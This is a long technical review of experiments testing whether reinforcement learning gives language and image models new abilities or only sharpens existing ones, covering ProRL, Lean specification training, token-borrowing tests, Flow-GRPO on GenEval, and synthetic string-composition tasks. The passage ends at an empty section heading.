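The best-known evidence for new ability is ProRL, a long training run by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The largest gains came on tasks the starting model was bad at. On several mathematical benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, coverage stayed flat or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues included ProRL when they counted the problems gained and lost through training, and they found more losses than gains. These results are compatible if a long run adds skills in unfamiliar areas but narrows the range of problems the model can solve in familiar ones.

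Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, focused training on problems the model couldn't yet solve. Each of three rounds began by sampling 256 answers per problem to find those the model never or almost never solved. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the student trained on the solutions before GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

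The five base models left a total of 538 problems unsolved. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and failed 38 that they had solved before. Luck alone would have produced similar numbers of gains and losses, so it doesn't explain the improvement. But the teacher's solutions added outside information, and Cai and colleagues compare only the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full method, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed on its own. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions expands coverage, so someone who doubts that reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability could accept this whole result.

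The scores also have problems. Cai and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH500 in one attempt before training, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 76% for the base version. Two tables also give different first-attempt MATH500 scores for the same trained model, 63.9% and 46.1%. If many correct solutions were failing because of their format or length, the base model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely in these tests, from a 24-point gain in pass@256 to an 18-point loss.

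In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. Pass@32 rose as well. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same training questions, fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then slightly lowered it.

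Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening appears only when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning. Their own results may support this, but it can't be a general rule, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models lost coverage without any supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 samples, where many of Yue and colleagues' trained models would still have been ahead of their base models. Some of the earliest saved versions also failed to improve with certain random seeds, and the reported scores come from the runs that worked.

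The results on harder problems show that much still depends on pre-training. Reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH than on GSM8K. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger, but quadrupling the size of the model did not.

The clearest gain at a large budget comes from formal programming. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A specification states exactly which program outputs are correct. They fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 on examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The table compares the model's performance on 300 test problems before and after reinforcement learning.

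| Samples per problem | Fine-tuned model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| 8 | – | 88.2% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

With 8 attempts, the trained model did better than the fine-tuned model did with 256. When both had 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model didn't, and missed only 1 that the fine-tuned model solved, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

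Partial credit and practice at repair help explain why this result differs from those in mathematics. A specification earned 0.1 if it didn't compile, 0.2 if it failed when the tests ran, 0.4 if it failed the final quality check, and 1 if it passed everything. In 37% of the groups for this task, no sample passed everything, so the model would have learned nothing from them under a pass-or-fail reward. With partial credit, 88% of those groups still contained better and worse attempts to learn from. The model also practised repairing its failed attempts using compiler messages and feedback from language-model judges. In Li and Liu's terms, this is close to barrier-crossing discovery, where saving partial progress makes a practically absent solution reachable.

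The comparison has two limits. It started from a fine-tuned model that was still new to the task, not from the base model. Similar judges also helped decide both the rewards and the test scores, so the model might have learned to produce what they accept. Expert reviewers found 90 of 100 accepted specifications correct, which suggests this effect was minor. First-attempt success also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a benchmark that compares each specification with one written by experts.

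### Borrowing a few tokens

Counting solved problems can't show what changed inside a solution. To study this, Zhang and colleagues modified how a base model generates answers and measured how much of the gain from training each change reproduced. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

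They first tried power sampling, which sharpens the base model without any training or reward. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature also sharpens the model, but it adjusts one token at a time without considering how likely the rest of the response is, as power sampling does. Exact power sampling would require a list of all possible responses, so the method approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and accepting or rejecting the changes according to their probability.

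On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, about 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For two other models, it recovered 19% and 27% of the gain. On AIME, it gave no overall improvement over having the base model always choose its most likely next token. Power sampling scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for the simpler method.

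The difference between the benchmarks makes sense because power sampling favours solutions to which the model already gives high probability, whether or not they are right. This helps a little on MATH-500, where the model is usually right, but on AIME the model is wrong nine times in ten. If a wrong solution is twice as likely as the correct one, power sampling makes it 16 times as likely as the correct one. The sampler also handled long answers poorly. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so a better implementation might score somewhat higher.

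Zhang and colleagues then generated responses with the base model, substituting the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions. At all other positions, the base model sampled a token as usual. The hybrid scored 18.4% on AIME, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain in three pairs of models.

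Borrowing 4% of tokens from the trained model is a larger intervention than the percentage suggests. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so a typical response contained about 250 borrowed tokens, each of which affected what the base model wrote next. The base model's own responses were only about half as long. Choosing where to borrow also required running the trained model at every step.

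The trained model tends to begin with "Alright, I have this problem", and the first token borrowed from it was "Alright" in all 1,920 hybrid responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it generate the rest without help. The next table compares this test with their others.

| How the response was generated | AIME, pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
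| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | Below the base model |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| The same, with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

One word can recover a third of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably leads the base model to use a style of working it had already learned. The exact share is uncertain because the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

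The later choices matter more and are harder to imitate. After the same opening, using the trained model's tokens added 5.2 points. Using the base model's most probable tokens at the same positions added only 1.5, so most of the benefit came from which tokens the trained model chose and not just from less random selection. The trained model also stops to reflect more often, writing "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by rule cut accuracy by more than half. In a sample of successful hybrid responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

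Zhang and colleagues also compared coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model no longer led. The hybrid solved 67.5%. A control that generated 92% of its responses entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model had about the same first-attempt accuracy as the hybrid but solved only 61.5%. Mixing the models within a response apparently kept most of the trained model's better choices and more of the base model's variety. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for its lead over the base model is weaker, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points.

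### Why neither slogan fits

Sharpening explains much of this. The base model generated 96% of the hybrid's tokens, one opening word recovered a third of the gain, and the base model matched the trained one at 256 attempts. But if sharpening means making the model's likeliest responses even likelier, power sampling should have worked on AIME, and it didn't. Unlike power sampling, reinforcement learning used a reward for correctness, so it could make a correct response more common even if the base model was more likely to give a different one.

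The view that reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning fits the lopsided result in Lean, but it is harder to reconcile with the AIME experiment, where the trained model solved no more problems than its base model when both had enough attempts. The two models may still have solved different problems, despite their equal totals, and the hybrid's higher coverage suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its total indicates.

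Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution depends on eight decisions, and the base model makes the right choice at each one 30% of the time. It gets all eight right only once in about 15,000 attempts, so it has less than a 2% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If training raises each 30% to 90%, the model solves the problem 43% of the time. Researchers looking at single decisions could correctly call this sharpening, because the base model often made each right choice already, while those counting solved problems could correctly call it new coverage, because the solution was previously out of practical reach.

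This also helps explain why the results depend so much on the task and the training. When the base model already finds complete solutions fairly often, as on most mathematical benchmarks, reinforcement learning mainly makes them more frequent and may lose some rare ones. It is more likely to extend the range of problems the model can solve when the model can produce the parts of a solution but rarely puts them together, and when partial credit, feedback or easier problems give training something to reinforce. Synthetic tasks test this more cleanly because the experimenter knows which parts the model has practised.

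### Small experiments and famous proofs

The public experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most trained them for a few hundred steps, often on mathematics alone. Leading companies train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning, and these models now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, published that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

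A proof like that is new reasoning by any ordinary standard, and it makes it hard to argue that models trained this way can only repeat what people have already written. But it doesn't show which stage of training made the proof possible. The base model may have been able to find the construction on rare attempts, or the ability may have developed during long reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparisons of the models behind such proofs with their base models at equal numbers of attempts. Without those comparisons, the small experiments are the best evidence of what reinforcement learning adds, but they may be a poor guide to its effects at the largest scale.

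### What prediction loss misses

Pre-training improves a model by reducing its prediction loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the next token of real text. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. Both are attractive measures of capability because they can be computed without test questions and change smoothly as models improve.

A base model's prediction loss can be quite informative about its performance after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pre-training loss predicted final performance well. Models with more pre-training also improved faster, and the same pattern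 appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning works better after more relevant pre-training.

Prediction loss is much less useful for comparing models after reinforcement learning. This became a policy matter in November 2026, when OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity, which is calculated from prediction loss, as the measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push laboratories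 towards more reinforcement learning.

The experiments on small models suggest why he may be right. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not accurate predictions of text. If a base model already predicts text as well as it can, any change that helps it solve more problems will leave its predictions the same or slightly worse. Prediction loss also weights every token equally, while the gain in reasoning can depend on a small share of tokens. Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version gave the same next token the highest probability at about 96% of positions in the hybrid's responses, yet the trained version solved nearly twice as many AIME problems on the first attempt.

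## Does reinforcement learning teach image models to compose a scene?

Preference training did little to help SDXL put objects in the right place. Reinforcement learning with an object detector as the reward has done much better on a newer model. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The position score improved most, from 0.24 to 0.99.

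Like the gains in mathematics, the improvement could be sharpening or new coverage. GenEval tests each skill separately, so researchers can determine which it is for each skill.

### Adding randomness to a deterministic sampler

GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt, so it needs attempts that differ and a way to calculate how probable each one was. Stable Diffusion's usual sampler is poorly suited to this because the seed and the prompt determine every later step.

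Let t be the noise level, which falls from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished picture. At each step the network looks at the current picture x and predicts a direction v, and the sampler moves x along it. Liu and colleagues add two terms to this step:

x_next = x + v Δt + (σ²/2t) × (x + (1 − t)v) Δt + σ √|Δt| × ε

Δt is negative because t is falling. The last term adds fresh random noise, where ε is a draw from a normal distribution and σ sets the strength. The term before it removes a little of the old noise to offset the new, using x + (1 − t)v, the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture. For example, at t = 0.5 with σ = 0.7 and a step of 0.1, the removal lowers the noise level from 0.5 to 0.451 and the fresh noise brings it back to about 0.502. Each path is now random, but with small steps the model still produces the same overall range of pictures.

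Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve centred on a point the network computes, so its probability is easy to calculate. Training moves the centre towards steps that led to above-average pictures, but it can't change the curve's width. A language model can learn to vary its answers more, but as Zhang and Liu point out, this kind of image model can't widen its search on a prompt where every attempt fails.

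Liu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt during training, using only 10 sampling steps per picture, compared with 40 in testing. The 10-step pictures had blurred details and odd colours, but they were good enough to rank, and training ran more than four times as fast.

### Different gains for different skills

In November 2026, Zhang and Liu compared the public Flow-GRPO model with its base model on GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which had appeared in training. Both models used the same 32 seeds for each prompt. A picture counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's own rule often allows extras, so the stricter rule lowers the overall scores, to 51% for the base model and 91% for the Flow-GRPO model.

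| Skill | Base, 1 sample | Base, 32 samples | Trained, 1 sample | Trained, 32 samples | Base samples needed to match 1 trained sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 32 |
| Attribute binding | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |

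Zhang and Liu use several measurements to tell sharpening from new coverage:

| Measurement | Sharpening | New coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Base samples needed to match one trained sample | A few | More than the budget |
| Coverage at 32 samples | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Prompts the base model never solved | Stay unsolved | Often solved |
| Success rate on a prompt after training | Depends on the rate before | Doesn't depend on it |

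The results for objects, counting and colours show sharpening. The base model already solved 347 of the 353 prompts in these categories at least once, leaving only six where training could add coverage, so the results are weak evidence about whether training can extend coverage.

The results for position were different. The base model never solved 31 of the 100 position prompts in 32 samples each, but the trained model solved those 31 in 93% of its samples. When Zhang and Liu gave the base model 128 samples per prompt, it still failed on 11 of the 31. It solved 89% of all the position prompts at least once, fewer than the trained model solved with a single sample.

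For position prompts, the starting success rate also made almost no difference to the final one. Prompts that the base model had solved 0 times, 1 or 2 times, and 3 to 8 times in 32 samples ended at 93%, 91% and 97%. For the other skills together, the same groups ended at 31%, 44% and 82%. Zhang and Liu give this evidence the most weight, because under ordinary sharpening the prompts that started lowest should also finish lowest.

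Attribute binding shows some of both effects. Training raised coverage from 90% to 98%, but the trained model succeeded only 24% of the time on the ten prompts the base model had never solved. How the gain is classified also depends on the scoring rule. Under GenEval's official rule it counts as sharpening, because the base model had failed six of those ten prompts only because its images contained extra objects.

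A separate Flow-GRPO model, trained to write requested text in its pictures, also gave mixed results. On 200 new prompts, it got the text exactly right in 64% of samples, compared with 19% for the base model. It succeeded at least once on 37 of the 42 strings that the base model never got right, but its average accuracy across those 42 was only 35%. Coverage rose most for long strings, which the base model found hardest.

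Across the whole benchmark, the base model needs an average of 31 samples to match one sample from the trained model. It needs between 4 and 10 for five of the skills and more than 128 for position, so the average describes none of them. Averages over mathematics benchmarks could hide a similar mixture, which may be one reason the studies of language models disagree.

### Why position improved so much

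Zhang and Liu propose that training produces new coverage when many prompts fail for the same reason, the model succeeds on some of them, and those prompts make up enough of the training data. Position prompts meet all three conditions. Relation words seem to have little effect on the base model's images, whatever the objects are, yet 16% of its samples are correct, and position prompts made up 41% of the training set.

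A picture with both objects in the wrong arrangement earns a reward of 0.75, and only the right arrangement earns 1. If no picture in a group has the right arrangement, the model can still learn to draw both objects, but it learns nothing about where to put them. It has to learn that from other prompts where some attempts succeed. Practice on easy graphs helped Prakash and Buvanesh's language model with hard ones in the same way.

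The explanation fits the results, but Zhang and Liu didn't measure whether different position prompts push the network's weights in the same direction. Results from the released model also can't separate the three conditions, because position had both the most training prompts and the most room to improve. Counting made up 29% of the training set, but its coverage was already 99%.

### Purple bears and the KL penalty

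Some failures have a cause unique to one prompt. For example, the base model tends to draw "a purple bear" as a toy, which GenEval's detector rejects. After training, the model still drew toys and still scored zero. Training on counting or placing objects does not push the model to interpret "bear" differently, and the KL penalty discourages that change.

A Flow-GRPO model trained without the penalty drew purple animals and passed on all 32 seeds. It also passed 31 out of 32 times on "a brown orange", which it drew as a dried slice. The model trained with the penalty kept coloring the fruit orange and never passed. In both cases, the model could be trained to draw the desired picture, but the penalty had prevented it.

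Removing the penalty made the images much worse in other ways. Every picture had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. For "a white sandwich", the base model succeeded on 9 of 32 seeds, the model trained with the penalty on 27 and the model trained without it on 1. Both trained models scored 0.95 on GenEval in Liu and colleagues' tests, so that score alone would not reveal the difference. On a separate measure of image quality, the base model scored 4.07, the model trained with the penalty 4.01 and the model trained without it 2.77.

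Even with the penalty, pictures for the same prompt became more alike. The average distance between pairs of pictures, which Zhang and Liu measured in the features of a vision network, fell by a third. Failed pictures tend to vary more, so removing them could explain some of this, but the distance between correct pictures fell almost as much. On position prompts, the trained model usually drew the same layout, with two separate objects on a plain background.

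### Practised and unfamiliar objects

If training taught the model what "left of" means, it should help with all objects. Zhang and Liu tested this by training their own model on position prompts that used 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object. The table shows single-sample success on prompts with two practised objects and on prompts with two held-out ones. "Unsolved" prompts are those the base model failed in all 32 samples.

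| Pictures used in training | Practised objects, all prompts | Practised objects, unsolved prompts | Held-out objects, all prompts | Held-out objects, unsolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 23% | 31% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

The model first became more reliable on prompts it could already sometimes solve, and it improved equally on those with practised and unpractised objects. It later began to solve prompts it hadn't solved before, mostly ones with practised objects. Practising the exact prompt didn't seem to matter, since success after 78,000 pictures was 53% both on the 50 test prompts that had appeared in training and on the 9 that hadn't. These results suggest that the model was learning to place particular objects rather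 than one general rule, but they come from a single small run with only 13 and 17 unsolved prompts in the two groups.

Longer training seems to narrow the gap. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 kinds of object and tested it on the other 20, its position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84. Training with two to four objects also helped it draw five or six, though it still succeeded only 48% of the time, up from 13%.

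### How many samples training is worth

Without any further training, a user can generate several pictures from the base model and keep the best. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) calculated how many base-model pictures it takes to match one from the Flow-GRPO model and called this number the exchange rate. The test used 398 new prompts, of which 258 were harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector recognizes and 140 used everyday objects that it doesn't.

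Bhatnagar wrote down the plan for the main comparison before generating any test pictures. The base model would generate 16 pictures, a vision-language model (which takes in images as well as text) would pick one, and that picture would be compared with a single picture from the trained model. The vision-language model rated each picture by its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture showed what the prompt described. Bhatnagar added the human checks later, some of them also planned in advance. Three people who didn't know which model had made each picture supplied 6,371 labels.

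The table shows how people judged the chosen picture from the base model against one picture from the trained model. Negative numbers mean the trained model did better.

| Who chose the base picture | All prompts | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, from 16 (first check) | −5.5 points | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Vision-language model, from 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
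| Larger vision-language model, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The overall figure again combines two very different results. For prompts that didn't specify a position, people found a correct picture among the base model's first three 76.2% of the time, about the same as the 75.9% for a single picture from the trained model. For prompts that did specify a position, they found a correct picture among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, compared with 92% for a single picture from the trained model.

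In this part of the test, people looked through the base model's pictures until they accepted one, so the base model had up to eight chances to have a picture accepted by mistake. This bias favors the base model, so the true exchange rate for prompts without a position may be somewhat higher than three. It also makes the trained model's lead on position more convincing.

On tasks it wasn't trained on, the trained model could even do worse than selection from the base model's samples. Flow-GRPO's counting prompts each named only one kind of object. On prompts that named two, such as "three books and four bottles", people accepted 37% of the pictures chosen from 16 base samples but only 18% of single pictures from the trained model.

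Bhatnagar also looked for prompts that only one model could solve. With up to 128 attempts each, the trained model alone solved 20 of the 398 prompts, and the base model alone solved 3. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of the 20 it had missed. Eight of the ten it still missed combined a position with unusual colours, as in "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". A success rate of one in several hundred is too low for most people to rely on.

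These results also test the formula for ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If correct pictures earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula predicts the same rise in log-odds for every prompt. Bhatnagar measured an average rise of 1.80, which multiplies the odds of a correct picture by about six. But the rise varied far more between prompts than chance would explain, and it was larger where the base model was weak. Flow-GRPO gives partial credit and applies the penalty at every step, so the formula does not describe it exactly. Still, one would expect this pattern if learning from one prompt carried over to others.

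### Why automatic judges disagree

Bhatnagar used two automatic judges, a detector that applies GenEval's rules and a vision-language model that answers questions about each picture. The table compares their judgments with human judgments of the same 796 pictures, two for each prompt.

| Judge | Best of 16 base pictures | One trained picture | Difference | Correct pictures accepted (base / trained) | Wrong pictures accepted (base / trained) |
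|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 points | – | – |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 79% / 90% | 14% / 9% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95% / 95% | 35% / 19% |

The detector overstates the benefit of training because it rejects more of the base model's correct pictures than of the trained model's. Most of the extra rejections come from its colour check, which uses the same colour classifier that the trained model was trained to satisfy through the reward. Using a classifier from another source reduced the bias but did not remove it, so the trained model may have learned to draw colours that any colour classifier can easily identify.

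The vision-language judge errs the other way because of how the base pictures were chosen. A similar model had already picked each one from 16 candidates, so the wrong pictures that remained often had mistakes such models miss. The judge missed many of these mistakes, as did two other vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large.

In the second human check, the vision-language judge's bias was larger, while the detector's was small enough to be due to chance. Averaged over both checks, the detector overestimated the trained model's lead by 4.5 points and the vision-language judge underestimated it by 8 points. A researcher comparing training with sampling could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which judge they chose.

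Zhang and Liu judged every picture with the detector that had supplied the reward and used no human labels, so the bias could make training look more valuable for colours than it is. It doesn't explain the result for position, where people accepted 92% of the trained model's pictures.

### When training pays off

Either model takes 1.75 seconds to generate one image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Generating 16 and choosing one takes 28.7 seconds. Flow-GRPO's training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of its code repository, so it saves computing time over choosing from 16 images only after about 267,000 prompts. A newer method that needs about 90 hours on faster processors would start saving time after about 36,000.

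If a user needs only a few thousand pictures and doesn't need objects in particular positions, sampling from the base model takes less compute than training and gives more variety. Sampling works especially well with a reliable checker. When a program read the text in each picture and compared it with the request, the base model needed only 5.6 samples to match the model trained to write text. When positions matter, sampling is a poor substitute for training at any realistic number of samples.

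### Deficit or preference?

Good evidence supports Zhang and Liu's description of the base model's problem with positions as "a layout the model prefers, not an object it cannot draw". When prompted for "a dog right of a tie", the base model drew both objects in 30 of 32 pictures, usually with the dog wearing the tie, but never put them side by side as asked. On the 31 position prompts it had failed to solve in 32 samples, it drew both objects in 28% of 128 samples but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. The trained model arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

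Bhatnagar found further support by having one model start a picture and the other finish it, on 33 prompts where training had helped a lot. When the trained model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model ran the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, 30% remained. The early steps set the coarse structure of a picture, so the base model can evidently finish a scene that the trained model has composed well.

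But under the 2021 definition, a misaligned model must also be able to tell which output the user wants, and it isn't clear that the base model can. When it drew both objects, it placed them correctly 21% of the time for both "left of" and "right of", as a model that ignored those words might. The rates for "above" and "below" were 62% and 45%. A picture can't satisfy both, so if the model ignored the words, these two rates should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 107%, but the prompts named different objects, so this is only weak evidence that the words have some effect.

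The most likely explanation is that the model responds weakly to relation words and strongly tends to draw objects in their usual arrangements. Bhatnagar cites earlier work that attributes part of the weakness to training captions, which rarely describe positions. Nobody rewarded the model for putting ties on dogs, so post-training has no earlier reward to correct and has to teach the model to follow relation words. That makes the failure closer to a capability deficit, even though the model can draw every object involved. The purple bear is closer to a preference, because the model draws one reasonable meaning of the word and the detector checks for another.

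The model's improvement may also be narrower than its GenEval score suggests. Bhatnagar cites other researchers who found that models trained this way handle complex relations poorly and lose accuracy when prompts are reworded. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses more varied prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, a large gain that still leaves many failures.

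A simple experiment would help show whether a base model misplaces objects out of habit or because it doesn't respond to the position word in the prompt. A researcher could keep the seed fixed, change "left" to "right" and see whether the objects move. If they shift even slightly in the requested direction, the model already responds to the word, and training can strengthen that response. If the layout stays the same across many seeds and objects, the model probably never learned what the word means.

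## What happens when a model has the parts of a skill but not the whole?

An image model may draw a dog and a tie well but still fail to put them side by side. Language models have similar trouble with tasks that combine several operations. Researchers can study this with synthetic tasks, where they control exactly which operations a model has practised. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but in most of these experiments it worked only when the model could already combine them occasionally.

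### Two measurements

Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning starts. The first is whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k with as many samples as practical. The second is whether the model can perform each primitive alone when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation to apply. The primitive score is the success rate on the weakest primitive, since one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong. A model that performs three primitives correctly 99%, 95% and 40% of the time scores 40%.

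| Regime | Do complete solutions appear? | Does each primitive work alone? | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Yes | Yes | Reinforcement learning on final answers |
| Composition-limited | Rarely or never | Yes | Reinforcement learning if some attempts succeed; otherwise worked combinations, a curriculum or rewards for partial progress |
| Acquisition-limited | Rarely or never | No | Teach the missing primitives first |
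| Diagnostic mismatch | Yes | No | Check the tests |

A diagnostic mismatch occurs when a model solves a task but fails the test for a skill the task supposedly needs. Qu recommends reading the successful solutions. If they use a different method, the list of required skills was wrong. If they use the skill correctly, the test for it is faulty. If the reasoning doesn't support the answer, the model has probably found a shortcut that won't work on other problems.

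Qu leaves the cut-offs between "yes" and "no" to the experimenter, who should fix them before training. The weakest-primitive score also doesn't account for how errors compound. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 35% of the time, even if the model has no difficulty combining them. Before concluding that a model has trouble combining steps, a researcher should compare its success rate on the whole task with the product of its success rates on the steps.

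### The string experiment

Qu tested this scheme on three small models, using strings of five digits. Each problem combined two to four operations, with at least one rotation (move the first digit to the end) and at least one addition (add three to the first digit and drop any carry). A program checked every intermediate string, so a correct final answer reached by luck didn't count.

The table shows first-attempt success on 150 new problems before and after GRPO. "Mixed examples" are worked solutions that use both operations.

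| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
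| Both, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Models that had practised both operations separately were nearly perfect at each, so errors in single steps can't explain why they never solved a mixed problem. Reinforcement learning didn't help the two Qwen models, as expected if no group of samples contained a success. A hundred mixed examples were enough to raise Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 6.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.2%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 samples rose from 18% to 48%, so the model didn't only get more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

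Gemma improved without any mixed examples, even though it had solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once before reinforcement learning. If Gemma could solve the same share of test problems, there would be a 64% chance that a 150-problem test contained none it could solve. Anyone predicting whether reinforcement learning can start should therefore sample the model on many of the training prompts.

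The experiment may make combining skills look easier to learn than it is. There are only 22 ways to order two to four operations that include both kinds, so 300 examples could show each one about 14 times. The models may have learned those particular sequences rather than a general way of chaining operations. Testing them on sequences of five or six operations would help determine which they learned.

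### A primitive that works only inside a solution

The models trained on rotation and then on 300 mixed examples had seen addition only as part of longer solutions. Before reinforcement learning, they solved between 3 and 14 of the 150 mixed problems at least once, and every correct solution included an addition. Yet when the prompt asked for an addition alone, they succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time.

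Qu's scheme would class these models as acquisition-limited and recommend teaching them addition first, but reinforcement learning worked without that step. The models could already add in at least some contexts, which the test of the single operation did not detect.

The models may have failed because every single-operation prompt in their training asked for a rotation, so they learned to rotate whenever they saw a prompt of that form. If a model returns a rotated string when asked to add three, the form of the prompt is probably triggering the wrong operation. A fairer test would ask for the addition in the middle of a longer solution, where the model had practised it.

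Qu concedes that the experiment doesn't show that primitive scores add any predictive value beyond sampling complete solutions. Some results do suggest that the primitives matter, though. With the same 300 mixed examples, Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.1% if it had been trained on addition separately and 0.3% if it hadn't. Among the Gemma models, the one that could do both operations but had solved no test problems ended at 47.6%, while the one that had solved a few but failed at addition on its own ended at 23.4%.

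### The handoff curve

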